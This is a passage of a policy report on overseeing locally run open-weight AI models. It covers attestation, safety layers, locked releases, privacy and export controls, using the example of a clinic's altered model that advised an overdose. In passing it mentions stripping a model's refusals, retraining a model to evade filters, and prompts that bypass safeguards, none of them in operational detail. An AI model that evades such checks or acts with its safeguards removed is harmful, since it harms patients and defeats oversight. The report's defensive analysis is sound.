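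The rules on use are no clearer. More than 60 percent of the 500 models have permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which grant rights so broad that they leave little room for a separate list of forbidden uses. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the models' cards don't mention it.

The proposed remedy combines a standard "safety card", a standard acceptable-use policy, and a licence written for models that includes the policy. The safety card would list the original model, any merging, and every model whose answers or judgements shaped the training. It would describe how the model responded to direct requests, role-play and gradual pressure over a long conversation, and how much effort it took to remove the safeguards. Anyone who altered the model would have to update or replace the card and test again.

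If everyone in Larch's chain had done this, the clinic would have known that its copy had lost its refusals and that nobody had tested it on medical questions. But the template is several pages long and has no field for compression, which can also weaken refusals. A volunteer who publishes hundreds of compressed copies will not fill it in by hand. Chae and colleagues suggest that repositories could automatically copy information about a model's origins to its derivatives and give well-documented models more prominence. Both ideas seem more promising than relying on the licence, because a developer rarely finds out that someone has broken it.

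### Counting without identifying anyone

Forms and registers can collect information from organisations, but most people who run a model at home will never fill one in. Sokhansanj calls for ways to document local use that preserve privacy, but does not specify a method. One candidate is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects.

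Suppose a program for running local models asks its users whether their model has had its refusals removed. Before each answer, the user's computer makes a random choice. With probability 0.5 it sends the true answer. Otherwise it flips a virtual coin and sends "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The maker of the program cannot tell which answers are true, but it can estimate the overall rate. If p is the true share of users with such models, the expected share of "yes" answers is

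λ = 0.5p + 0.25

because a quarter of all answers are "yes" by chance. Rearranging gives

p = (λ − 0.25) / 0.5

If 30 percent of the answers are "yes", the estimate is (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 10 percent. Only one in four people who answered "yes" would have such a model, so a single answer is weak evidence about the person who gave it.

Privacy makes the estimate less precise. With n answers, its standard error is

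√(λ(1 − λ)/n) / 0.5

For 10,000 answers the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so a 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 8 to 12 percent. If everyone had answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would have been 0.3 points. The private survey therefore needs about nine times as many answers to be equally precise. This makes it good for measuring common practices, such as using compressed models, but poor for rare ones. If one user in a thousand were running a model for fraud, 10,000 answers would be too few to distinguish that from none.

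To protect users, the program should also make its random choice once and keep sending the same answer. If it chose again every week, someone with an altered model would send "yes" about 15 times in 20 weeks and someone without one about five times, so whoever collects the answers could soon tell which users had altered models. The answers should also pass through an intermediary that removes the user's network address.

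A more serious problem arises if people with altered models are more likely to switch reporting off. Suppose that 10 percent of all users have altered models, and that 60 percent of them switch reporting off, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. Of every 1,000 users, 40 with altered models and 720 without would still report. The survey would give an estimate of 40 / 760, or 5.3 percent, which is about half the true figure. Collecting more answers would reduce the margin of error but not correct this bias.

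If the maker knew that 240 of every 1,000 users had switched reporting off, it could calculate that the true share of users with an altered model was between 4 percent, if none of the 240 had one, and 28 percent, if all of them did. But people can install these programs from many places and use them offline, so the maker may not know how many users aren't reporting.

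## Checks on the running model: hardware, software and partial release

A clinic that registers its copy of Larch might name the wrong version, by mistake or to avoid trouble. A regulator could check the entry through attestation, in which the hardware issues a cryptographic proof of which software or model it is running. Users can also add safety layers, and developers can release a model in ways that let them keep some control.

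### How a chip proves what it has loaded

Some processors can create a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the rest of the computer cannot read or secretly change. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain that the hardware encrypts this memory with keys that even the machine's main operating system does not have. If the clinic ran Larch in such an area, a regulator could check it over the internet:

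1. The regulator's computer sends a random number to the clinic's server.
2. The server's processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the software in the protected area, and that software calculates one of Larch's weights.
3. The processor signs both fingerprints and the random number with a secret key held in the hardware.
4. The regulator's computer confirms the signature with the chip maker's certificate and compares the fingerprints with approved values, which Intel calls "golden measurements".

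The random number prevents the clinic from sending an old report again.

NVIDIA's attestation proves that a graphics chip is genuine and runs authentic firmware. The details it reports, listed in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, include the driver and firmware versions but do not identify a model, so the clinic's software has to add the weights' fingerprint to the report.

Someone also has to keep the list of approved values. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a service that stores signed values for the company's own products. Nobody could store values for every derivative of every model, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. But the clinic could test its own version and submit the fingerprint for approval.

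A successful check proves that the machine loaded a particular file, but not that the file is safe or that anyone is using it well. The faulty dose checker would have passed if the regulator had approved it before anybody noticed the error. A nurse could also use a different model on a laptop without changing the server's report.

### Attestation on data-centre chips

NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists three data-centre graphics chips, the H100, H200 and B200, and a server version of the RTX Pro 6000, but no gaming cards. Even the DGX Spark, a small desktop machine that NVIDIA sells for AI work, does not support confidential computing, according to a reply on the company's forum (*Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*). A hospital with a recent server may therefore be able to attest its model this way, but a hobbyist with a gaming card cannot.

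On supported chips, the protection can be cheap. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same server with protection on and off:

| Use | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One chip, adapted software | Under 1% |
| A 229-billion-parameter model on four chips | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight chips | About 3% |
| One chip, standard software | About 35–39% |
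| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |

The graphics chip calculates about as fast with protection as without it. The encrypted link to the main processor, however, adds a delay of at least about 12 microseconds to every instruction the processor sends. When several graphics chips work together, encrypting the traffic between them adds a second delay, which accounts for the whole slowdown in training. In a single-chip test that imitated text generation, with about 181 instructions per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling all the instructions into one cut the slowdown to about 4 percent.

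*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) traces the losses it measured to the link with the main processor, but describes the overall loss as "not settled". *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the loss shrinks when a server handles more requests together. A clinic where one nurse at a time asks a question would benefit less from this, so it would depend more on well-configured software. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation itself takes.

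Physical access is a more serious problem than speed. The operator of a local model usually owns the machine and can open it. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a cheap attack that defeats the latest protections from all three major chip makers. The attacker needs access to the hardware and control of the operating system, and the owner of a server has both.

Few hospitals would tamper with a server to deceive a regulator, and an inspection might reveal the tampering. A criminal doesn't need to attack the chip, because the owner can leave the protected mode off.

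### Attestation on home computers and phones

Players of the video game *Call of Duty* already accept attestation at home. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) explains that some of its games require a security chip and Secure Boot, which makes sure a computer starts in a trusted state. External servers verify these settings, which makes it harder for cheats to send false information. A later update, *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026), puts players whose computers do not meet the requirements into separate matching pools. Honest players can also fail these checks, and Activision acknowledges that faults in firmware, hardware or the operating system may be responsible.

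Players put up with Activision's check because they want to play against others online. Someone with a downloaded model needs nothing from a server, so they would face no comparable penalty for refusing a check. Activision's check also concerns how the computer starts and its security settings, so it would not identify a model that the owner opened afterwards.

Phones also have protected areas, but these usually run small programs. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TZ-LLM*, adapted one to run language models, so that a company could put a proprietary model on a phone without letting the user copy it. The weights stay encrypted in storage, and the system decrypts them in the order the calculation uses them, while the chip works on earlier parts. Without such techniques, preparing an 8-billion-parameter model took 11.6 seconds.

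On a development board with a phone-class chip, Wang and colleagues' system took 5.2 to 28.3 percent longer to produce the first token than an unprotected version, and generated later text 1.3 to 4.9 percent more slowly. The system is not designed to defend against physical attacks on the memory. It hides the weights from the phone's owner and does not report to a regulator, but the results suggest that protection need not make models too slow for phones.

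### How ready the hardware is

Two papers by Ansari rate such methods as already deployable, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) covers controls on chips, and the other, from September, covers models in use.

| Method | Paper | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a chip's location by timing its replies | April | Near-term | Software can do it with several dozen reference servers |
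| Remote attestation | April | Near-term, but needs research to withstand governments | Commercial versions exist, but owners can attack the hardware |
| Proving what a protected program did | April | Needs research | Weak against some attacks, and limited to single chips |
| Counting a chip's operations | April | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Off-switches inside chips | April | Needs research | New chips take years to design and to replace old ones |
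| Attesting a model in use | September | Near-term | The technology exists, but the major model services don't offer it |
| A certificate for each answer | September | Needs research | Nobody has put it into production |
| Mathematical proof of which model answered | September | Needs research | The proofs take far too much computing power |

If each answer came with a certificate, investigators of the overdose could confirm that this copy of Larch gave this advice in reply to the nurse's question. A mathematical proof would do much the same without requiring trust in a chip, but so far researchers have demonstrated this only on small models.

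Ansari rated attestation higher in September than in April mainly because the question was different. The April rating was about whether attestation gives proof that a regulator could rely on, while the September rating was about whether the commercial technology exists. One reason Ansari gave in April, that protected mode worked on only one graphics chip at a time, is also out of date, because NVIDIA now lists several configurations with more than one.

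Ansari's September paper makes a good case for attestation over filters. Someone who retrains a model can teach it to get around a filter that depends on the model's own behaviour, but retraining changes the fingerprint that attestation checks. But the paper rates none of its methods adequate against a government that runs models on its own infrastructure.

The paper also concedes that a model on a consumer's machine has "no shared monitoring substrate at all", and it falls back on controls in the chips. This fallback is weak for local use. Most chip controls in the April paper are meant to catch very large training runs, and ordinary use of a model involves far less computation. A common rule of thumb puts inference at two operations per parameter for each token, so a 500-token rejection email from Larch takes about

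2 × 30 billion × 500 = 3 × 10¹³ operations.

The landlord would have to write more than 300 billion such emails to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for training. A much lower limit would catch him, but it would also catch almost everyone else who uses a local model. Ansari cites a warning that limits low enough to stop attacks with small models would disrupt much harmless academic and business work. Counting operations also cannot distinguish a discriminatory email from a fair one of the same length.

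Chip controls would also arrive slowly. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough machines had the new chips. People could keep using their old graphics cards throughout. Remote off-switches also raise a political problem, because they would give the few countries that control chip production power over everyone else's computers.

### Safety layers that users configure

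Sokhansanj proposes an "ethical runtime environment", an optional layer of software around a local model. The user could configure, change or turn off this layer, so it would depend on the owner's cooperation from the start. A therapist might use it to block text that could harm vulnerable patients, and parents might use it to set limits for their children. Researchers working on dangerous subjects could have it log what the model does.

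The layer could also check whether someone had tampered with the model. Sokhansanj notes that attackers can replace a legitimate model in a repository with a malicious one. The layer would warn users about such a swap but still let them alter their models on purpose. Another component, an "ethical governor", would shut the model down when it crossed a boundary, unless the user expressly allowed it to continue.

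These ideas still need to be developed and tested. Sokhansanj expects people to reject layers that slow the model down or require technical skill, and suggests starting with small open-source prototypes that work with popular programs for running local models.

The layer is meant for careful users and professionals, who want protection from their own mistakes. The people who most need checking will switch it off, as they can any filter outside the weights, and a fraudster would not install it.

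That defence works well for the clinic. A rule that stopped any dose above a drug's usual maximum could have caught the overdose before the nurse acted on it. An integrity check would have warned the clinic that the hobbyist's file was not the original Larch, if the clinic had the original's fingerprint to compare. Neither measure would require the clinic to distrust its own staff.

It works less well for the landlord. He has no criminal intent, but his mistakes hurt his applicants rather than him, so he has little reason to install a fairness check. Careless people whose mistakes hurt others are probably more common than fraudsters, and a purely voluntary tool will miss many of them.

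But whoever controls the machine can make the layer compulsory for others. A hospital could lock the settings on its computers so that nurses couldn't change them, and an insurer could ask for the layer before covering the hospital's use of AI. Attestation would let the hospital prove to the insurer, without sending any patient's data, that the layer was running. Requiring the layer goes further than Sokhansanj, who wants such layers to stay optional.

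### Releases that keep part of the control

A developer that has not yet published a model has more options. The simplest is a hosted trial, such as Z.ai's for GLM-5.3. The developer pays for the servers and delays the release, and it can see requests and misuse only until it publishes the weights. People who plan to misuse the model can wait for the download. Because the trial gives no access to the weights, it also does not show what people will do when they can alter them.

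#### A model split between device and server

A developer could also publish only some of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own server. The user's device would do the first part of each calculation and send the intermediate results to the server, which would finish the calculation. The developer would know which accounts used the model and how much, could cut off any of them, and could correct a fault by replacing the layers it kept.

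The user could no longer run the model offline, and it would be slower. If the device has to wait for the server at every token and each round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the model cannot produce more than 20 tokens a second. The user would also lose some privacy, because the intermediate numbers can reveal a good deal about the user's text.

A determined user could also get around the split by training a substitute for the missing layers. Wang and colleagues review a related design in which a device keeps some weights in its protected area and disguises the rest. They cite research showing that attackers can defeat the disguise using publicly available models. A split model would probably be easiest to complete if it resembled a public one.

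#### Weights locked to particular hardware

In a locked release, users download the whole model in encrypted form. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes how software on the user's machine sends evidence about the hardware to a verifier, which releases the decryption key only if the evidence is satisfactory. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* offers this kind of protection for proprietary models on customers' own premises.

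If Larch's developer ran the key service, it would learn which approved machines started the model and when, but not what anyone asked the model. The developer could also refuse to issue keys for a faulty version. That would be close to a recall, because each machine would have to stop using that version once it restarted or its key expired.

The clinic would need a supported server and would suffer the slowdowns described above. It could not freely inspect or fine-tune the weights, and it might lose its dose checker if the developer went out of business. The lock also depends on the security of every machine that receives a key, because if one owner extracts the weights, everyone else can use the unlocked copy.

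#### Encrypted inference

Many people choose local models because they don't want a company to read their requests. With encrypted inference, they could use a hosted model without that risk. One method, homomorphic encryption, lets a server run the model on a request the user has encrypted and return an encrypted answer that only the user can read. The method takes so much extra computation that it suits small models much better than large ones.

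A faster method is to run the model in a protected area on the server, which the user's software checks by attestation before sending anything. Asad and Grunseid's measurements suggest that this slows the model by only a few percent, but the user has to trust the chip maker and the physical security of the data centre.

With either method, the company still knows who its customers are and how much they use the model, and it can correct the model for all of them at once. But it cannot read their requests, so misuse is harder to notice. A filter in the protected area could refuse dangerous requests and report only how many it had blocked. The company could publish the filter's code so that users could confirm, again by attestation, that it did nothing else. A regulator would then get that count, but would have no conversation to examine when the filter made a mistake.

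### Models that are already public

A developer cannot split or lock a model after publishing its weights, because people can keep using the complete copies they have. The developer could lock an improved successor, but users who disliked the lock could stay with the old version or switch to a competitor's open-weight model. A lock would therefore work best on a model clearly better than anything already public.

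Attestation, configurable safety layers and encrypted inference work with existing models if the operator or host agrees to use them. The clinic could attest its copy of Larch now if it had a suitable server. It could also encrypt its own fine-tuned version, which may have memorised details from patients' notes, and allow only its own machines to decrypt it.

Regulators could encourage this as Activision does, by tying the check to something people want. A health insurer might pay for AI-assisted dosing only if the clinic could attest that it was running a registered version of the model. If a version proved faulty, the regulator could withdraw its approval, and each clinic running it would fail the next check. The landlord has no insurer to satisfy, so his laptop would remain outside the scheme unless a court or housing authority demanded proof of what he was running.

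## Privacy, freedom and the alternatives to watching local use

If the landlord refuses attestation and never mentions Larch to anyone, an authority could see how he uses it only by inspecting his computer. Many people think no authority should have the power to inspect private computers. Their arguments matter even to a government that distrusts landlords, because the same power would apply to the computers of patients, lawyers and dissidents.

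### Why private use might deserve to stay private

A patient who tells her doctor about her symptoms has not agreed to share them with an AI company. Sokhansanj gives the example of an offline chatbot that helps people manage high blood pressure. A hosting company can promise to delete such conversations, but a court can order it to keep them. In May 2025 a US judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted, and the order stood for more than four months. If those users had run local models instead, OpenAI would not have held their chats.

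Dissidents face greater danger. In Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, describes an activist planning a protest overnight with an AI assistant. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, a government can ask the company for her records, or a spy can steal them. If she uses a local model, no company has her records. Gladstein says the foundation has equipped dozens of rights advocates with AI assistants in the past year. Activists have used such tools to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

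Gladstein's evidence is his own experience, but the threat is real, since OpenAI's transparency reports show that it gives some user data to governments. He goes too far in calling open weights the only way for a dissident to use AI without leaking information. Encrypted inference could offer much of the same privacy on a company's servers, if the dissident could reach them. A local model doesn't protect her from police who seize her laptop and find saved conversations. Gladstein also concedes that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants activists need, so activists who have only a phone gain little for now.

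Sokhansanj argues that hosting companies' restrictions often block legitimate requests about education or political organising, which gives a few companies influence over what millions of people can discuss. He regards monitoring personal computers as both impractical and a violation of rights. Monitoring would become more practical if the makers of operating systems built it into every new laptop, but people would have the same right to be left alone.

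### When the harm falls on somebody else

Sokhansanj accepts that the qualities that make local AI private also undermine measures against harm. The case for privacy is strongest when users risk only their own interests, and two US Supreme Court decisions show how a legal system can separate such conduct from conduct that harms others. In 1969, in *Stanley v. Georgia*, the court held that a state could not punish someone merely for having obscene films at home. In 1990, in *Osborne v. Ohio*, it let a state punish private possession of child abuse images, because making and trading them harms children. But the second decision did not permit police to search every home for such images.

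Harm to others can therefore justify a rule and a search for evidence without justifying constant observation of everyone. Medical confidentiality protects the patient, so the clinic can't use it to hide from her how its model calculated her overdose. The landlord's applicants have a similar claim to the records about them, but not to his other conversations with Larch.

A harder case is someone who uses a local model to plan how to start an epidemic. There is no victim to complain until the disease is already spreading, and the police have no suspect to search. The argument for letting governments monitor private computers has to rest mainly on cases like this, where the harm would be enormous and the only warning signs might be on the machine.

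### What scanning private devices has cost

Governments and companies have already argued about whether to search everyone's devices to catch a few serious criminals. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare a digital fingerprint of each photo with those of known child abuse images before uploading the photo to iCloud storage. Apple's staff would review an account only after about 30 matches, and the company put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at one in a trillion per year.

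Apple's plan addressed a serious problem, since NCMEC received over 36 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2023, nearly all from online companies, and companies cannot scan files they are unable to read. But within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted a version of the fingerprinting software from Apple's phones and made two different images with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch such false matches. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It later explained that scanning could create new openings for data thieves and lead to demands for other kinds of surveillance.

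False alarms have hurt people even when companies scan only their own servers. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor, and the pictures uploaded automatically to Google. Google reported him and closed his account. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account, as the New York Times reported the following year.

Scanning for misuse of AI would probably cause far more false alarms than Apple's plan to look for copies of images that experts had already identified as illegal. Nobody has a list of criminal prompts, so the software would have to guess a person's purpose from the text, and a novelist may ask the same question about poison as someone planning a murder. Suppose it scanned 10 million computers, of which 1,000 belonged to criminals. If it caught 90 percent of the criminals and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else, the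 police would receive 900 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones.

The second drawback is weaker security. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), 14 computer scientists warned that scanning software on a device gives attackers a new target with access to private data. On a computer with a local model, that data could include medical notes or a journalist's sources. The scanner would also do little to stop determined criminals, because the owner of an ordinary computer can install an operating system that doesn't include it.

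Finally, a system built for one purpose tends to be used for others. In 2004 the British telecoms company BT introduced a filter to block websites containing child abuse images. In 2011 the High Court ordered BT to use the same technology against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. Blocking pirate sites may be reasonable, but the public had accepted the filter for a different reason. An authoritarian government could similarly use a scanner built to detect dangerous biology to look for plans to protest, perhaps just by changing the list of subjects.

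These precedents suggest that monitoring local AI would burden millions of honest people and miss many of the criminals it was meant to catch, though it might still prevent some harm. A government can instead restrict which models people download, defend the places where harm occurs, or divide oversight among many bodies.

### Restricting models before people can download them

The US government has mostly tried to restrict models through export controls. A rule from January 2025 required licences for exporting the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, including any later fine-tuning. But it exempted published weights, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains, so it barely affected local use. The government abandoned the rule in May 2025.

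In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic hosts. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) attributes the reversal partly to the comparable models available elsewhere.

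An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, points out that one such model appeared the day after the order, when China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Z.ai must have prepared the release beforehand, so the timing does not show that the order drove users to China. The release does show that the order could achieve little alone, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points.

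The best time to act is before a model is published, and China may be moving towards doing so. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, which would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft excludes access through websites, apps and the interfaces that other programs use, so the controls would not cover the kind of access in which a company can still see the requests. The draft also excludes anything already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

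In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models. In the summer, China had not yet settled whether to keep supporting them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that President Xi had called for both openness and control in one speech. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Chinese officials had also discussed curbs on advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, including a ban on publishing them.

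#### Would users simply switch to foreign models?

More than 230 companies and organisations have signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter first published in July. According to Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, the letter warns that American restrictions on open-weight models could undermine competition and drive more users to Chinese systems. Hedlin similarly wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models of its own so that it does not leave the field to China.

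Many signatories profit from open-weight models because they sell the chips and servers that run them. But their argument holds as long as good foreign models remain available. In early December the most capable open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a ban on publishing American weights would not have stopped anyone from getting it. Such a ban might have made local use less safe. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites US government tests in which prompts bypassed the safeguards of Chinese models far more easily than those of American ones.

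The argument would be much weaker if China also restricted its models. Existing copies would still circulate, but they would gradually become outdated. Sharma (2026) similarly notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that countries building on Chinese models can keep the weights they have forever but depend on Chinese companies for the next release. A country that wanted to slow the spread of dangerous abilities would therefore gain more from an agreement with the other main suppliers than from acting alone.

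#### Who would enforce a ban, and what would it prevent?

Some researchers want restrictions regardless. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory safety reviews must be backed by a ban on models that fail, because companies could otherwise ignore the results. It also quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread around the world within minutes. Both arguments have merit. A government can order repositories and cloud companies on its territory to remove a model, which would affect most people who want to run one with a trillion parameters but would hardly affect someone who keeps a model the size of Larch on a laptop.

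US restrictions on models already in circulation have been narrower. Sharma observes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing. For instance, a defence bill passed in December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. She doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) also ask whether anyone could implement a ban, and how it would affect countries that want control over their own AI.

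Legal writers disagree about whether restrictions on AI models would violate free speech rights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reasons that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly give instructions to machines. Another Lawfare article calls language models a form of "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, which would make restrictions much harder to defend in court. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, that some safety laws would be constitutional and others would not.

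Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections from the start, since nobody knows how the courts will rule. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in 1965. A censor had to decide quickly, go to court to uphold a ban, and prove in court that the film was unprotected. Under similar rules, an AI agency would need good evidence that a model was dangerous before it could block its release.

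That evidence is often weak. The Wire China warns that without reliable tests for dangerous abilities, officials will misjudge some models, and one wrongly approved open-weight model could spread worldwide. Thresholds based on computing power are easy to apply but do not measure danger directly. *Beyond the Binary* instead proposes letting developers release a model more openly when they have stronger evidence that it is safe. An article in Just Security also favors judging each model's risks over imposing export controls, which it expects people to get around.

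There is more agreement on this than the public quarrel suggests. Gladstein accuses the top American AI companies of opposing open-weight models, but Amodei has denied wanting a ban and supports mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*. Under the Manhattan Institute's proposal, AI companies would get protection from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model had passed such tests by independent evaluators.

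All these proposals are meant to prevent severe harm from very capable models. None of them would let an authority detect that a landlord's copy of Larch rejects applicants with foreign names.

### Defences that work whichever model someone used

An authority can catch that landlord without knowing that Larch exists. It can send him pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare his replies. US housing officials have long used such paired tests. A 2012 national study using more than 8,000 tests found that landlords and agents told Black renters about 11 percent fewer homes than equally qualified white renters. The method measures how landlords treat applicants, so it works equally well whether the decision comes from a hosted model or the landlord's own prejudice. Proving discrimination by one small landlord is harder, because he may receive too few applications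 to show a clear pattern.

Screening DNA orders protects against a much rarer and more severe harm. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed between June and August 2025 that their advanced models often showed more biological expertise than human experts. But anyone who wants to build a virus needs physical DNA as well as advice, and many companies that make DNA check orders against a list of dangerous sequences.

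Researchers led by Microsoft tested this defence in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. They used openly available AI tools to redesign 72 dangerous proteins, producing tens of thousands of variants with unfamiliar sequences. Existing screening programs missed many of them. After their makers updated them, the programs detected about 97 percent of the variants most likely to still work. The researchers never made the variants, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. Still, the makers had only a few programs to fix, and nobody could have fixed every copy of the design tools.

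Screening DNA orders works only if the companies do it well. In another experiment, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site, so they don't need a supplier, much as people who run AI locally don't need a hosting company.

Repairing software works on the same principle, because an attack fails once the flaw it exploits is gone. AI can speed up the repairs. In a DARPA contest that ended in August 2025, automated systems found 54 of 63 flaws planted in widely used software and fixed 43. But repairs protect only the machines that install them. Microsoft published a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, and two months later the attack disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, many of which had not installed the fix.

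Banks look for fraud in payments, so they do not need to know who or what wrote the scam message. UK Finance, the industry's trade body, reports that banks prevented £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, about two-thirds of what criminals attempted. Banks do less well when fraudsters persuade customers to send the money themselves, which is where a fluent AI model helps fraudsters most. Victims lost about £450 million this way that year. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most of these victims, up to £85,000 each, and the sender's and recipient's banks share the cost. Both banks therefore have a financial reason to stop scams, including those that start on a local model.

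Defences of this kind need a third party who can intervene, such as a DNA supplier or a bank. With sexual images made without consent, a third party can intervene only if the maker posts them. A 2025 US law requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, whatever tool made them, but by then the victim has already suffered and other copies may survive. If someone uses a local model to write threats and delivers them on paper, no company can stop them.

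### Dividing oversight among many bodies

No single authority supervises landlords, DNA suppliers and banks. Sokhansanj proposes accepting this and governing local AI polycentrically, through many decision-makers who act independently but take account of one another. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom developed the idea while studying how communities manage fisheries, forests and water.

One of her examples is the fishing town of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s boats fought over the best fishing spots, so the fishers listed all the spots and drew lots for them each September. Each boat moved to the next spot every day, which gave everyone a turn at the good ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, because anyone who took another boat's spot would meet its rightful user there. Outside officials would have needed many inspectors to do the same.

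For local AI, a medical regulator could supervise the clinic's dose checker, and a housing authority could supervise the landlord's decisions. Repositories could set rules for uploads, and developers' communities could review each other's work. Each body would know its field better than a central AI agency could, and none would need access to everyone's computers. If one body adopted a bad rule, the others could learn from the mistake.

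But local AI lacks much of what made Alanya succeed. The fishers knew each other and could see who was fishing where. People who alter models may be anonymous, live in different countries and never meet anyone their work harms. People who use models privately have little reason to fear punishment from their peers, who cannot see what they do.

Another weakness is coordination, since responsibility would be split. After the overdose, the medical regulator would know about the injury, the repository would have the faulty file, and the hobbyist would know what he had changed, but each might assume that somebody else was warning the other clinics. Enforcement would also be uneven, because hospitals have a regulator with inspectors, while a tenant may have only an underfunded housing office to turn to.

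Ostrom thought that larger bodies should handle some tasks. In the 1970s she and her colleagues studied policing in 80 American metropolitan areas. Small departments often did well at patrolling and answering calls, while crime laboratories and training worked better on a larger scale. Similarly, a national centre for local AI could test suspect files, keep the list of faulty versions and pass warnings between the smaller bodies, which would still decide what to do about their own clinics or landlords.
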